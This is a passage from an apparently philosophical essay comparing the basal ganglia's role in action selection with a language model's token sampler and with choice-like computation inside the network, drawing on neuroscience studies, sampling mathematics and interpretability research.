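A newer study of eye movements, the preprint *Parallel basal ganglia and frontal cortical outputs differentially encode context-dependent evaluation* (Yoshida, Krauzlis and Hikosaka, 2026), found something different in the basal ganglia. The researchers recorded from three monkeys that accepted or rejected offers presented one after another. An offer's value depended partly on the scene in which it appeared. The researchers compared neurons in the substantia nigra and the frontal eye field, two regions that send signals to the superior colliculus.

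Activity in the nigra mostly followed an offer's rank among those available in that scene. Rank explained this activity better than reward size or a combined measure of rank, reward, scene and waiting cost. Activity in the frontal eye field instead distinguished offers the monkey accepted from offers it rejected, and strongly reflected the target's direction. The pattern held in all three monkeys. Yoshida and colleagues describe this as a division of labour, with evaluation in the basal ganglia pathway and commitment in the cortical one.

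So in one study the output of the basal ganglia does not reflect the merits of the options until the monkey commits, and in the other it varies with their rank. The difference may come from the body part (arm or eye), the output nucleus, or the kind of information, since the evidence from the markers kept changing, whereas the monkey could know an offer's rank at once. But both studies found the clearest signs of a settled choice, or of the competition leading to it, in the cortex.

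A ranking is also an odd output for a selector, because it looks more like salience, the selector's input, than like a clean switch to one winner. The ranking could still affect the outcome, because the nigra inhibits the colliculus and might inhibit it less for a better-ranked offer. In that case, the last step of the choice would take place in the colliculus, where the two pathways meet.

### What remains when the output is damaged

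Pallidotomy, an operation that destroys part of the internal globus pallidus, improves movement in Parkinson's disease. It also improves chorea and dystonia, which cause unwanted movements or muscle contractions. The traditional account explains only the first result. It says that this nucleus is too active in Parkinson's disease and holds back too much movement, so destroying part of it should help. In chorea and dystonia, the same account implies that the nucleus has too little output, so the operation should make them worse. Magnusson and Leventhal's review refers to this paradox in its title.

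Inactivating the internal globus pallidus in monkeys made their movements slower and smaller, but the animals could still carry out thoroughly learned sequences. This is a related difficulty for theories of selection, because if the output normally holds back every action except the winner, removing it should let many actions through at once. In *A neurocomputational view of the effects of Parkinson's disease on speech production*, Manes, Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out that patients can still speak after pallidotomy on both sides of the brain. They conclude that any contribution the basal ganglia make to adult speech is supplementary.

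Removing part of a working brain circuit can help, probably because a disordered signal can do more harm than no signal. In Parkinson's disease, neurons in the basal ganglia tend to fire together in a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second. Healthy brains produce this rhythm in short bursts, which seem to keep the current posture or activity stable. Magnusson and Leventhal suggest that the loss of dopamine may prolong these bursts and so prevent the patient from switching to a new movement. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience similarly attributes difficulty in starting a movement to an imbalance between the two pathways, with too much "No" relative to "Go", and explains that a complete lesion removes both.

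This would also explain why the effect of surgery depends on the patient. Pallidotomy sped up patients who had been slow but slowed those whose speed had been normal. The operation presumably removes both a harmful signal and a useful one, and the balance between them differs from patient to patient.

Defenders of selection reply that the damage is incomplete. Pallidotomy spares the nigra, the other output nucleus, and part of the globus pallidus itself. They also reply that a well-learned sequence is a poor test of choosing, because each step already determines the next. Manes and colleagues review evidence that the basal ganglia take an active part in learning a sequence, which is later stored elsewhere, perhaps in direct connections between areas of cortex. On this view, the damage should affect behavior when an animal has to choose between closely matched options or in an unfamiliar situation.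 Redgrave and colleagues also always allowed for selection elsewhere in the brain, which could keep behavior orderly when the central mechanism fails.

Bogacz and Gurney's theory is specifically about well-practised choices, so it can't be defended by saying that practised skills transfer to the cortex. The more other mechanisms can take over, the less reason there is to call the basal ganglia *the* selector.

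*Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* (Hoshi, 2013) describes monkeys that had learned to bend the wrist at a red signal and straighten it at a green one. When experimenters temporarily inactivated dorsal premotor cortex, the monkeys moved in the wrong direction. Inactivating ventral premotor cortex made their movements smaller and slower, much as inactivating the globus pallidus does. From recordings in a related task, Hoshi concluded that the basal ganglia help to determine the goal from what the animal sees, but that cortical areas are mainly responsible for specifying the action.

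The cortex can't be essential to all choosing, though. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience cites studies in which animals that had lost their whole neocortex kept remarkably good control of fine movements, driven by pathways from the basal ganglia to the brainstem. Lampreys have little cortex, yet their basal ganglia are organised much like those of rodents and primates. The division of labour found in monkeys may therefore have evolved as the cortex expanded.

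### The bottleneck

Humphries uses neuron counts to show that the basal ganglia pass their input through a small number of cells, which then have to influence a much larger population. In rats, the striatum of one hemisphere has about 2.8 million neurons, and the output nuclei together have about 30,000. Humphries estimated the size of the target population in mice from six experiments that used a tracer dye to show where neurons in the nigra send their connections. The estimate is between 13 and 154 target neurons for every neuron in the nigra, depending on how much of each target region the connections reach.

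Disinhibition makes this problem worse because, if an output neuron can only be on or off, it carries one bit of information, and the whole output of the mouse's substantia nigra carries only a few thousand bits. Disinhibition also gives no role to the increases in firing that many experiments have found.

Humphries proposes that each output neuron sets a weight. An output neuron connects strongly to some targets and weakly to others, so its firing produces a particular spread of inhibition. Adding together the spreads from many neurons can produce a wide range of patterns. If **a** lists the activity of the output neurons and **D** the strengths of their connections, the inhibition across the target is

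**f** = **D** × **a**

Changing a few numbers in **a** reshapes the whole of **f**, and both increases and decreases are useful.

His example is a map of places to look, with 20 rows and 20 columns. With one output neuron for each place, the map would need 400 neurons. If each neuron instead inhibits a whole row or column, 40 are enough. When the eyes are to move to one place, the neurons for its row and column pause, and inhibition is lowest where the two cross. If a second eye-catching target lies in the same column, it also loses some inhibition and the eyes might move to it too, but the neuron for its row can prevent this by firing faster.

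The bottleneck leaves enough capacity for selection. Picking one action out of a thousand takes only about ten bits, so a few thousand bits are plenty for a selector. The bottleneck is harder to reconcile with the idea that simple on-off signals control the details of movement. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience notes that the compression has encouraged the view that the basal ganglia choose one action at a time, but argues that 30,000 neurons are still many compared with the body's roughly 600 muscles, so the output could adjust many muscles in parallel.

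Humphries says that his proposal doesn't settle whether the basal ganglia choose an action or adjust how the animal performs it. In the map example, the weights select a target, but in the motor cortex similar weights might change the speed of a reach. The licking experiments don't show whether the output acts as weights or through ordinary disinhibition, because they pushed all the connections in the same direction at once. A better test would stimulate separate groups of output connections. If Humphries is right, stimulating different groups should produce different states in the cortex, and perhaps different behaviour.

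Recordings also cast doubt on whether basal ganglia output gates the thalamus as the traditional circuit requires. In singing zebra finches, researchers can record a thalamic neuron together with the pallidal input that inhibits it. Each pallidal spike silenced the thalamic neuron for only about five milliseconds, and the neuron's average firing rose during song even though its inhibitory input also increased. In monkeys making reaching movements, activity in the internal globus pallidus changed after activity in the thalamus, whereas a gate would have to change first. Magnusson and Leventhal suggest that the basal ganglia instead adjust the timing of signals from the thalamus to the motor cortex. Cortical activity goes through something like a cycle during a movement, so a signal's effect depends on when it arrives, as with a push on a swinging pendulum. The evidence for disinhibition is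 stronger in the brainstem, where most of it comes from studies of eye movements and Falasconi and colleagues' reaching task.

### Reaching and running

Two papers from 2026 suggest that basal ganglia output has more to do with the form of a movement than with choosing it. In the preprint *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, Ruan and Yin (2026) trained mice to reach through a slit for drops of water. Overall activity in the nigra rose during the reach, whereas simple disinhibition would lower it. Silencing the nigra with light for four seconds suppressed reaching, and activating it made the mice faster without lowering their success rate. A pause of only 12.5 milliseconds could abort a reach on its way out, while a burst of the same length sped up the paw and changed its path but didn't change the order of the movements.

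These results conflict with the traditional model, but the silencing result may be weaker evidence against it than it seems. In Falasconi and colleagues' account, a movement depends on some neurons pausing while others fire faster. Silencing them all would release the reach along with everything that competes with it, so it isn't surprising that the reach fails. Ruan and Yin's single-cell recordings are also consistent with a release at the start. As the paw lifted, slightly more neurons decreased their firing than increased it, and the balance reversed only afterwards. The effect of activation is harder to reconcile with gating, since more inhibition should have made reaching more difficult. Ruan and Yin acknowledge that an earlier study did find that activation impaired reaching. They suggest that extra activity makes the circuit better at building up a motor command over time, but call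 this explanation speculative.

When a drug-based method silenced the substantia nigra more broadly but less completely, the mice got the water as often as before, but their movements were slower and shorter, and they needed more attempts. Similarly, monkeys with an inactivated globus pallidus still perform the correct action, but weakly.

Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, recorded 731 neurons in the substantia nigra of three rats running on a treadmill. The neurons' firing was related mainly to the rat's position and speed. The same rats then learned to press two levers, a movement of about three centimetres that takes a fraction of a second. The neurons' firing again followed position and speed, with its range adjusted to the much smaller movement. Neurons projecting to the motor thalamus and those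 projecting to a locomotor region of the brainstem carried similar signals.

A selector with separate channels has no obvious need for a general speed signal sent to several places at once. But in the treadmill task, the activity of only about 15 percent of the neurons correlated with position or speed clearly above chance, so most of the nucleus may have been doing something else. Both tasks also rewarded rats for performing one trained movement well, and experiments like this are much better at detecting signals about performance than signals about choice.

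### What each role would mean for the argument

If the basal ganglia make the choice, the first premise is correct as written. The best evidence that they do is that they release particular movements in the brainstem, but this evidence comes mainly from animals making movements they had already learned. When monkeys had to weigh changing evidence, activity in the output nucleus showed no sign of the comparison before the monkeys committed to a choice.

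The basal ganglia might instead control when the animal commits. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* describes Nambu's theory, in which the cortex chooses the response. The cortex first triggers a general stop through the subthalamic nucleus, and the direct route then releases the chosen response at the right moment. Thura and colleagues' urgency signal has a similar role but acts earlier, while the options are still competing. Timing can still affect the choice. If the first few markers favour the wrong target, a monkey that commits early will choose wrongly, when it might have chosen correctly by waiting. On this account the basal ganglia affect which option wins without comparing the options. They would then be a precedent for whatever part of an AI system determines when deliberation stops, and would offer little support for a part that picks among candidates.

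A third possibility is that the output sets the vigour of a movement, meaning its speed and size. Inactivation experiments support this possibility best. If the output did only this, the first premise would be false, since making an action stronger isn't choosing it. But the same mechanism could both set vigour and select actions. In Prescott and colleagues' robot, a half-open gate weakened an action and a shut gate prevented it.

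If the basal ganglia shape movements in progress, as Ruan and Yin propose, they contribute to the content of the action. That arguably involves them more closely in what the animal does than choosing between finished proposals would. But it doesn't support the argument, which depends on a part that lets proposals through without contributing to their content.

The remaining possibility is that the basal ganglia bias a choice that other structures complete. In Manes and colleagues' model of speech, plans for successive words compete in the supplementary motor area, a region of the cortex, by inhibiting one another. The basal ganglia support the current word's plan until they detect that the word is finished, then withdraw their support, and the next plan wins. Yoshida and colleagues' ranking signal could act similarly on the colliculus, and so could the votes that Computational Cognitive Neuroscience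 describes.

The idea that the basal ganglia bias the choice fits the widest range of the evidence. It explains why shifting their output in either direction changes behaviour, why removing much of that output leaves practised choices intact, and why signs of the final choice appear in the cortex. The roles aren't exclusive, though, and the circuits for the eyes, the limbs and speech may not all work alike. The argument's first premise is therefore safer as the claim that the basal ganglia *help* to select among proposals. This weaker claim is also true of premotor cortex and the superior colliculus, so it gives a precedent for counting a contributor to selection as part of the agent, but not for treating one component as the place where the agent's choices are made.

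## What a token sampler does with a network's scores

The argument from the brain depends on finding a part of an AI system that does work comparable to the basal ganglia's. The token sampler is the simplest candidate. It is a few lines of code, so nobody disputes what it does, and one line computes nearly the same formula that Bogacz and Gurney proposed for the basal ganglia. It is less obvious how much this similarity supports the argument.

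### One step of generation

Suppose an agent that repairs programs has written "The next step is to", and only three tokens could follow: "run", "read" and "edit". The network gives them logits, or raw scores, of 2, 1 and 0.5. (Real vocabularies are much larger. Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, ran most of their tests with 151,936 tokens.)

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) goes through the remaining steps as they appear in nanoGPT, a compact open-source program for training and running language models. The code divides every score by the temperature *T*. It may then discard all but the highest scores. Softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities:

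pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / T)

At a temperature of 1, which reproduces the distribution the network learned in training, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65. Dividing each by their sum, 11.76, gives "run" a 63 percent chance, "read" 23 percent and "edit" 14 percent.

To draw a token, the code lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. "Run" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.63, "read" covers 0.63 to 0.86, and "edit" covers the rest. The computer generates a number between 0 and 1, and the stretch it falls in determines the token, so 0.70 gives "read". *The Token Not Taken* points out that the number is only pseudo-random. A developer who controls the stream of numbers can repeat the draw exactly. The code adds the chosen token to the text, and the next step begins.

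*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) lists two common ways to discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* highest-scoring tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the example, either k = 2 or p = 0.8 removes "edit". With p = 0.6, only "run" is left, so it is always chosen.

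Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so it involves no randomness. It needs neither temperature nor softmax, because neither changes the ranking. The table gives each token's percentage chance of being chosen under several settings.

| Setting | "run" | "read" | "edit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 48 | 29 | 23 |
| Temperature 1 | 63 | 23 | 14 |
| Temperature 1, top two tokens only | 73 | 27 | 0 |
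| Temperature 1/2 | 84 | 11 | 4 |
| Temperature 1/3 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 |

### The same formula, used differently

At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of a token's probability is

ln pᵢ = sᵢ − ln Σₖ exp(sₖ)

This is Bogacz and Gurney's formula with scores in place of saliences. The scores 2, 1 and 0.5 match the saliences at the first step of the earlier example, so the probabilities are the same. The circuit kept waiting at that step, but the sampler picks a token immediately.

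The circuit acted at the third step, when the saliences had tripled to 6, 3 and 1.5 and the probabilities were 94, 5 and 1 percent. A temperature of 1/3 also triples the scores, so the sampler draws from the same distribution that the brain model reached by the third step.

Waiting for more evidence makes each option's total more reliable, which lowering the temperature can't do. Real evidence is noisy, but as it accumulates, the difference between a good option and a bad one grows in proportion to the time, while the noise in the totals grows only with the square root of the time. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps within one set of scores without adding any information, so if the highest-scoring option is a mistake, the sampler will choose it more often.

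Bogacz and Gurney's model multiplies the accumulated evidence by a gain, which is its version of temperature. The best gain is the average difference between the evidence for the right option and for the others, divided by the variance of the noise, so clearer evidence should count for more. With the values they took from a participant in an earlier experiment (a difference of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 0.33), the best gain is about 13. Setting it too high does little harm, because the rule then approaches another near-optimal one, in which the circuit acts when the evidence for the strongest option exceeds that for the second strongest by a fixed amount. The equivalent in a sampler is a very low temperature, which leads to greedy decoding.

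A probability of 0.94 also means different things in the two systems. In the brain model, it is the probability that the leading action really is the best supported one, and the circuit always releases that action. The sampler picks the token 94% of the time, so about one draw in seventeen produces something else. The brain model has plenty of noise, but all of it is in the evidence, and selecting an action from that evidence involves no chance.

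### Sampling as a noisy contest

A sampler can also skip the probabilities. In the Gumbel-max method, it generates a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token, converts it into noise with the formula

gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

and adds the noise to the token's score. The largest total wins. If the random numbers for "run", "read" and "edit" are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.87, so the sampler picks "read".

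Over many draws, this method picks each token exactly as often as softmax requires, because noise of this shape amounts to a race. Rearranging the total shows that the winner is the token with the smallest value of

(−ln uᵢ) / exp(sᵢ)

which behaves like the waiting time for a random event, such as a radioactive decay, that occurs at a rate of exp(sᵢ). "Run" has a rate of 7.39 out of a total of 11.76, so its event comes first 63 percent of the time.

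Picking the largest sᵢ/T + gᵢ is the same as picking the largest sᵢ + T × gᵢ, so the temperature sets how much noise is added to the scores. At a temperature of 1/3, the same random numbers give totals of 1.94, 1.50 and 0.62, and the sampler picks "run". At zero, the sampler adds no noise and picks the highest score, which is greedy decoding.

The sampler is then a noisy winner-take-all contest. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, connect this to Thurstone's 1927 theory of human choice. In it, each option's momentary impression is a stable value plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the strongest impression. Thurstone used normally distributed errors, but the errors have to follow the Gumbel distribution to reproduce softmax.

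This is probably the sampler's closest resemblance to a brain, but the brain would have to choose without waiting. A monkey choosing this way would watch the drifting dots for an instant and look in whichever direction its most active neurons favoured. Bogacz and Gurney's circuit delays the choice to average out noise, whereas a sampler adds noise by design.

The Gumbel method is also only one way to build a sampler. Another is to give each token an interval and pick the one whose interval contains a random number. This gives the same chances without any contest between tokens, but the two methods can respond differently to a change in scores. Suppose the random number is 0.85, just inside the interval for "read". If the score for "run" had been 1.47 instead of 2, the interval for "run" would have ended at 0.50 and the one for "read" at 0.81. The same number would then have picked "edit"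 instead of "read", even though the scores for those two hadn't changed. In the Gumbel method with the same noise, lowering the score for "run" can't switch the choice from "read" to "edit", because it leaves their totals unchanged.

Ravfogel and colleagues note that the usual definition of a language model does not specify which of these mechanisms draws the token. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the contest version to show how a text would have differed with the same luck but a different input. It records the noise, changes the model's input, and replays the same noise on the new scores. Two samplers can behave identically in every statistical test although only one of them contains a competition. If competition is what makes the basal ganglia's role special, some samplers have that role and others don't, and a user could not tell which from the text.

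### Whether softmax belongs to the network

The shared formula is softmax, so it matters whether softmax is part of the sampler, and papers differ on where the model ends and the sampler begins. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright, defines a language model as a function that outputs a probability distribution, and leaves the choice of a token to a separate procedure. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) likewise refers to the network's "final softmax layer", and treats each token as an action. *Heads or Tails* (2025) includes more in the model, defining it as a distribution paired with a sampling function, and adds a source of random numbers.

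*Taming AI Bots* (2023) describes the network and the sampler as two halves of a repeating cycle. The sampler comes at the end of one step or the start of the next, depending on which quantity one tracks.

Training gives a reason to count softmax as part of the network. *From Tokens To Agents* explains that training on text measures how surprising the correct next token was under the model's probabilities, then continues from the correct token whatever the model would have picked. The network's weights were therefore trained with softmax in place, while sampling had no effect on what came next. A reason against counting softmax as part of the network is that developers set the temperature, which the code applies before softmax. If softmax is inside the network, an outside setting is applied partway through it.

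Neither way of drawing the boundary between network and sampler helps the analogy much. If softmax belongs to the network, so does the formula shared with the brain model, and the sampler only makes a random draw, which the brain model doesn't have. If softmax belongs to the sampler, the sampler contains the shared formula but doesn't need it, because the Gumbel method can pick a token without computing the sum over all tokens. In the brain model that sum is the conflict term, which delays close decisions, but a sampler always picks immediately and has no use for that delay.

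Efficient software can remove the boundary between the network and the sampler. Ruiz and colleagues built the Gumbel method into the network's last matrix multiplication. Their program computes the scores for one block of the vocabulary at a time, adds the noise, keeps only the best token from each block and then compares the winners. It never stores the full list of scores in the chip's main memory, and it never computes a probability. This reduced the time per token by up to 10 percent in the models they tested. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) observes that a model could, in theory, do its own sampling if it received the noise as an input and could find the largest of several numbers.

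The sampler's integration with the network in code is therefore a poor guide to whether it is part of the agent. If it were a good guide, an engineer could change what the agent consists of by making the software faster, without changing any token's probability.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In Redgrave and colleagues' account, selection is needed because separate systems compete for the same limited resource. Tokens also compete for a limited resource, in a sense, since only one can occupy the next position in a text, but they are not separate systems. The network sums up the text so far in a single list of numbers and computes each token's score by multiplying that list by the token's own row of weights. Training adjusted the scores together, so those of "run" and "read" are already comparable, whereas an animal needs salience to make hunger and fear comparable.

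The sampler must also pick a token even when every option is poor, whereas the robot with the model basal ganglia could stand still when no behaviour won. As in Bogacz and Gurney's formula, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the sampler can't respond to the scores all being low. For an agent to wait or think further, the network has to give high scores to tokens that amount to waiting or thinking. The nearest thing to a threshold is separate from the draw. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, some programs that run language models stop early when the special end marker becomes probable enough, which ends the text but doesn't choose between ways of continuing it.

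An animal that eats first is still thirsty afterwards, and its thirst can win the next competition. Losing tokens don't carry over in this way, because the system that runs a language model discards the scores after each draw and the network computes new ones from the longer text. The sampler also gives no advantage to the token it has just picked, so if an agent sticks to a plan, it does so because of how the network responds to its own earlier words.

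The analogy holds better for truncation. Bogacz and Gurney suggested that competition within the cortex might filter out weakly supported actions before they reach the basal ganglia. Top-k sampling similarly filters out low-scoring tokens, although a developer usually sets the cut-off.

The most serious mismatch is that picking a token doesn't carry out an action. To test a program, the agent has to write the name of a tool, its arguments and the punctuation around them, and the test doesn't run until the controller reads the finished request. Suppose the request takes 20 tokens, and the network assigns a probability of 98 percent to the most likely token at each step. The sampler will then pick the most likely token at all 20 steps about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Many of the variations will be harmless, such as an equivalent way of writing an argument. The choice between tools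 may depend on a single draw, at the first token where their names differ.

Redgrave and colleagues pictured selection happening at several levels. Most of a sampler's draws are closer to the lowest level, because they determine how the agent carries out something that the earlier text has already made likely. Occasionally, a single draw determines what the agent does.

### How one token changes the next proposals

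The best defence of the analogy rests on those occasional draws. Every token a sampler picks becomes part of the input, and so changes the network's scores for the next token. The basal ganglia also influence the cortex, the source of the proposals they act on, through loops that return to it by way of the thalamus. Bogacz and Gurney suggested that this feedback may make evidence build up in the cortex, so that no separate mechanism is necessary. If that is right, a fair comparison would set the whole loop in the brain beside many steps of generation rather than a single draw.

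In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues measured how much one token can affect a model's final answer. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer a question step by step. At each position in the answer, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent, generated 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers.

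The correct answer to one question, about an actress, was Robin Tunney. At the start, about 40 percent of the continuations agreed on a single answer, and Tunney remained the most common answer until the 34th token. There the text falsely named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date, and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. If "Robin" had come next instead of "Mia", the final answers would have been completely different. The answer to a physics question depended on whether the model wrote a 9, to which it gave a probability of 54 percent, or an 8, to which it gave 29 percent.

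A statistical test found at least one sudden shift like this in 27 to 43 percent of the questions in the mathematics and question-answering tasks, but none in a simple task about coin flips. Some shifts occurred at tokens that look unimportant, such as an opening bracket.

This superficially resembles the brain model, because one of several possible answers gains a growing lead until it is nearly certain. But in the brain model, the lead grows because of new evidence about the world. GPT-3.5 received no new evidence about the actress, and one answer became nearly certain because of text the model had just written.

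Later work suggests that fewer draws matter. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with two small models on 100 multiple-choice questions. The mix of final answers seemed to jump at almost every token when there were few continuations per position, but most of the jumps disappeared with hundreds of continuations. The error shrank with the square root of the sample size, as it should if the jumps were chance variation in the measurement. Long stable stretches remained, separated by a few sharp forks. Both models have 8 billion parameters and wrote fairly short answers, so the pattern may differ for a large model working for hours.

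The forks seem to come around key steps in the reasoning. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses a model's confidence to decide where to branch its reasoning, found that on competition mathematics problems, 83 percent of the branching points came during or just after a key step, often in the middle of an equation. A sampler therefore affects the course of an agent's work at a few points, and the network's scores largely determine where they are.

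In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network needs the sampler to pick a single token by changing what the network receives after each draw. When they fed back an average of all the tokens, weighted by probability, performance usually fell. One model's score on a programming test dropped from 76 to 53 percent. When they fed back a blend that gave extra weight to the drawn token, accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points across four models and four tasks. If "run" were drawn in the example above, it would make up about 85 percent of the blend at a typical setting.

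Committing to one token is therefore useful in these models, which supports the reply. However, the models learned from text made of single tokens, so an average of many tokens is an unfamiliar input. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) feeds mixtures of several sampled tokens back to a model while it reasons, then returns to ordinary tokens. Committing to one token at every step may be a convention of current designs, necessary only for the final output.

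Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues also compare their results with human speech. A person who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole" by mistake, is unlikely to change the story to fit, while a language model might. They take this as a sign that people usually plan what they say, whereas language models decide as they go along, though this depends on how much the network settles internally before each draw.

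The example also exposes a weakness in the reply. The story would have gone the same way if a user had typed the word "hole" or a programmer had inserted it, because the network responds to the word however it got into the text. Feedback shows that the selected token strongly affects what the agent does next, but anything that can add a token to the text has the same kind of influence, including people and tools that nobody would count as part of the agent. The basal ganglia have a more particular role, since the loops in the brain let them influence the cortex while the options are still competing, whereas a sampler can influence the network only after the token is fixed.

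## Choices settled inside the network before a token is drawn

The network does a great deal of computation before the sampler receives the scores, and some of it may amount to choosing. For example, an agent could have nearly settled on running the tests before it writes "The next step is to". In that case the sampler only picks the words that express the choice, and the better counterpart of the basal ganglia is somewhere inside the network.

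### A rhyme prepared in advance

Rhyming verse is a good test of planning ahead, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word of a line may find that nothing fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhymes. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

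Individual neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive, and many match something a person can name, such as a word or a sound. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". The important ones were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, which had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

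A trace through a model that imitates Claude gives only a hypothesis about Claude itself, so the researchers also intervened in Claude. They suppressed the features for both candidate words and added one for "green" from another poem. This changed the likely last word when done at the line break and had no effect at any other position. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the middle of the line so that it led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

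In these cases the sampler picked tokens that led towards a word the network had already prepared. But two words were active at the line break, so the network had only narrowed the choice, and the experiments don't show when "habit" stopped being a candidate. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may sometimes improvise, or their method may have missed the plan. They get a satisfying account from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. A couplet also constrains the end of a line unusually tightly, so a model may plan a rhyme further ahead than it plans its next tool call.

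### Gates that appear with training

The rhyme result shows early preparation, but nothing that specifically resembles the basal ganglia. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, looked for a closer match. One of them, Michael Frank, had helped to build the brain models in which the basal ganglia open and close the gates of working memory. The group took a task from that research and trained small transformers on it. (The transformer is the network design behind most current language models.)

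Each item in the task consists of the name of one of two registers, a symbol, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. The network has to determine whether the symbol matches the one last stored in that register. It does this using attention, which retrieves information from earlier positions. Each earlier position has a key, a list of numbers that acts as a label, and the current position has a query. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's content the network passes to the current position.

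In the first network the group analysed, the keys worked like an input gate. Items marked "store" received 86.8 percent of the attention in the second layer, compared with 0.4 percent for items marked "ignore". The queries worked like an output gate, picking out the register to read. To test the role of the keys, the researchers changed one "store" to "ignore", computed the new keys, and substituted only those keys in a run on the original text. Attention moved away from the item every time, although the item was still marked "store" in the text.

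Of 20 networks trained from different starting points, five scored 100 percent and the rest between 94 and 99.99 percent. Many of the imperfect ones failed the tests for gating, so they had probably learned a different strategy that usually worked.

In a 2026 follow-up with the same title, Soni, Traylor and colleagues studied what makes the gates develop. Training produced them when both registers used the same symbols. When each register had its own symbols, the network could succeed without tracking which symbol belonged where, and the gates didn't develop. Networks with gates handled unfamiliar inputs and larger numbers of items better. Soni and colleagues conclude that gating is a response to the demands of managing memory, which brains and transformers can share even though they are built differently.

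*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) takes the opposite view, that ordinary attention has no separable equivalent of the gate in the basal ganglia. Both claims can be true, because a trained network can gate information without a separate part for gating. Its keys and queries come from the same layers that do the rest of its processing. This makes it more like the network of mutual inhibition than the central switch. The gates in these small networks are also limited in the same way as those in brain models of working memory, since they select what to remember rather than what to do.

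The results are less clear-cut in large models. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 pretrained models on a standard psychological task in which they read a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. Like people, they did worse as *N* grew. When a model missed a match, the attention heads (units of attention, several per layer) that mattered most for the task were usually attending to the right letter, so misdirected attention does not explain most misses. In roughly half of the misses, those heads attended to the right letter but still passed on the wrong answer. In about a third, they passed on the right answer and later layers lost it.

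Gong then tried two repairs. Lowering the temperature of the attention, which uses the same softmax formula as the sampler, made the heads concentrate more on their top choice but barely helped. Removing half of the information about which letters stood in the other positions improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *N*, with a typical gain about ten times that of the first repair. Concentrating more on the right item did little because the interference came from all the other items, whose content many heads in many layers had mixed in. Disabling the ten most important heads also did much less damage in larger models. If a large model has an internal selector, it doesn't seem to be a single identifiable gate.

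Even if the network contains a counterpart to the basal ganglia, that would not help the argument from the brain. The argument is meant to persuade people who think the agent is just the model, and they already count everything inside the network as part of the agent. If selection happens there, they have another reason not to count the sampler.

### Strengthening one answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried to influence a model's choice directly. They gave Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might assert that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. The model wrote out some reasoning, then a final answer.

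The study uses "belief" for the internal representation of a candidate answer, whether or not the model gives that answer. To measure a belief's strength, the researchers copied the model's internal state at many points into a separate run with a neutral prompt and checked whether the output mentioned Paris or New York. They counted an answer as more dominant if it appeared at more of these points. On a scale from −1 to 1, the true answer typically led by 0.45 in Gemma when the prompt contained no false claim. When the prompt simply asserted a false answer, the false answer led by 0.35. In Llama, the true answer still led after the false assertion, but its lead fell from 0.61 to 0.21.

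Next, the researchers found an internal state that contained the losing answer and added it to the computation at intervals during the model's reasoning, stopping before the final answer. This moved the final scores towards the losing answer in 67 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Those figures count any movement in the right direction, including movement too small to change the answer. If there are only two possible answers and the intervention cuts the leading answer's advantage from 6 points to 4, the probability of the other answer rises from 0.2 to 1.8 percent at a temperature of 1, and the sampler will still nearly always pick the leading answer.

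This kind of influence is fairly close to the role that best fits the evidence on the basal ganglia, which is to bias a choice that other structures complete. But the experiment doesn't separate the network's contribution from the sampler's. The model kept writing its reasoning during the intervention, so part of the effect may have passed through the words the sampler drew. A cleaner test would keep the written reasoning the same and change only the internal state. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also say it remains unclear which components make a model converge on one option.

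### Words put into a model's mouth

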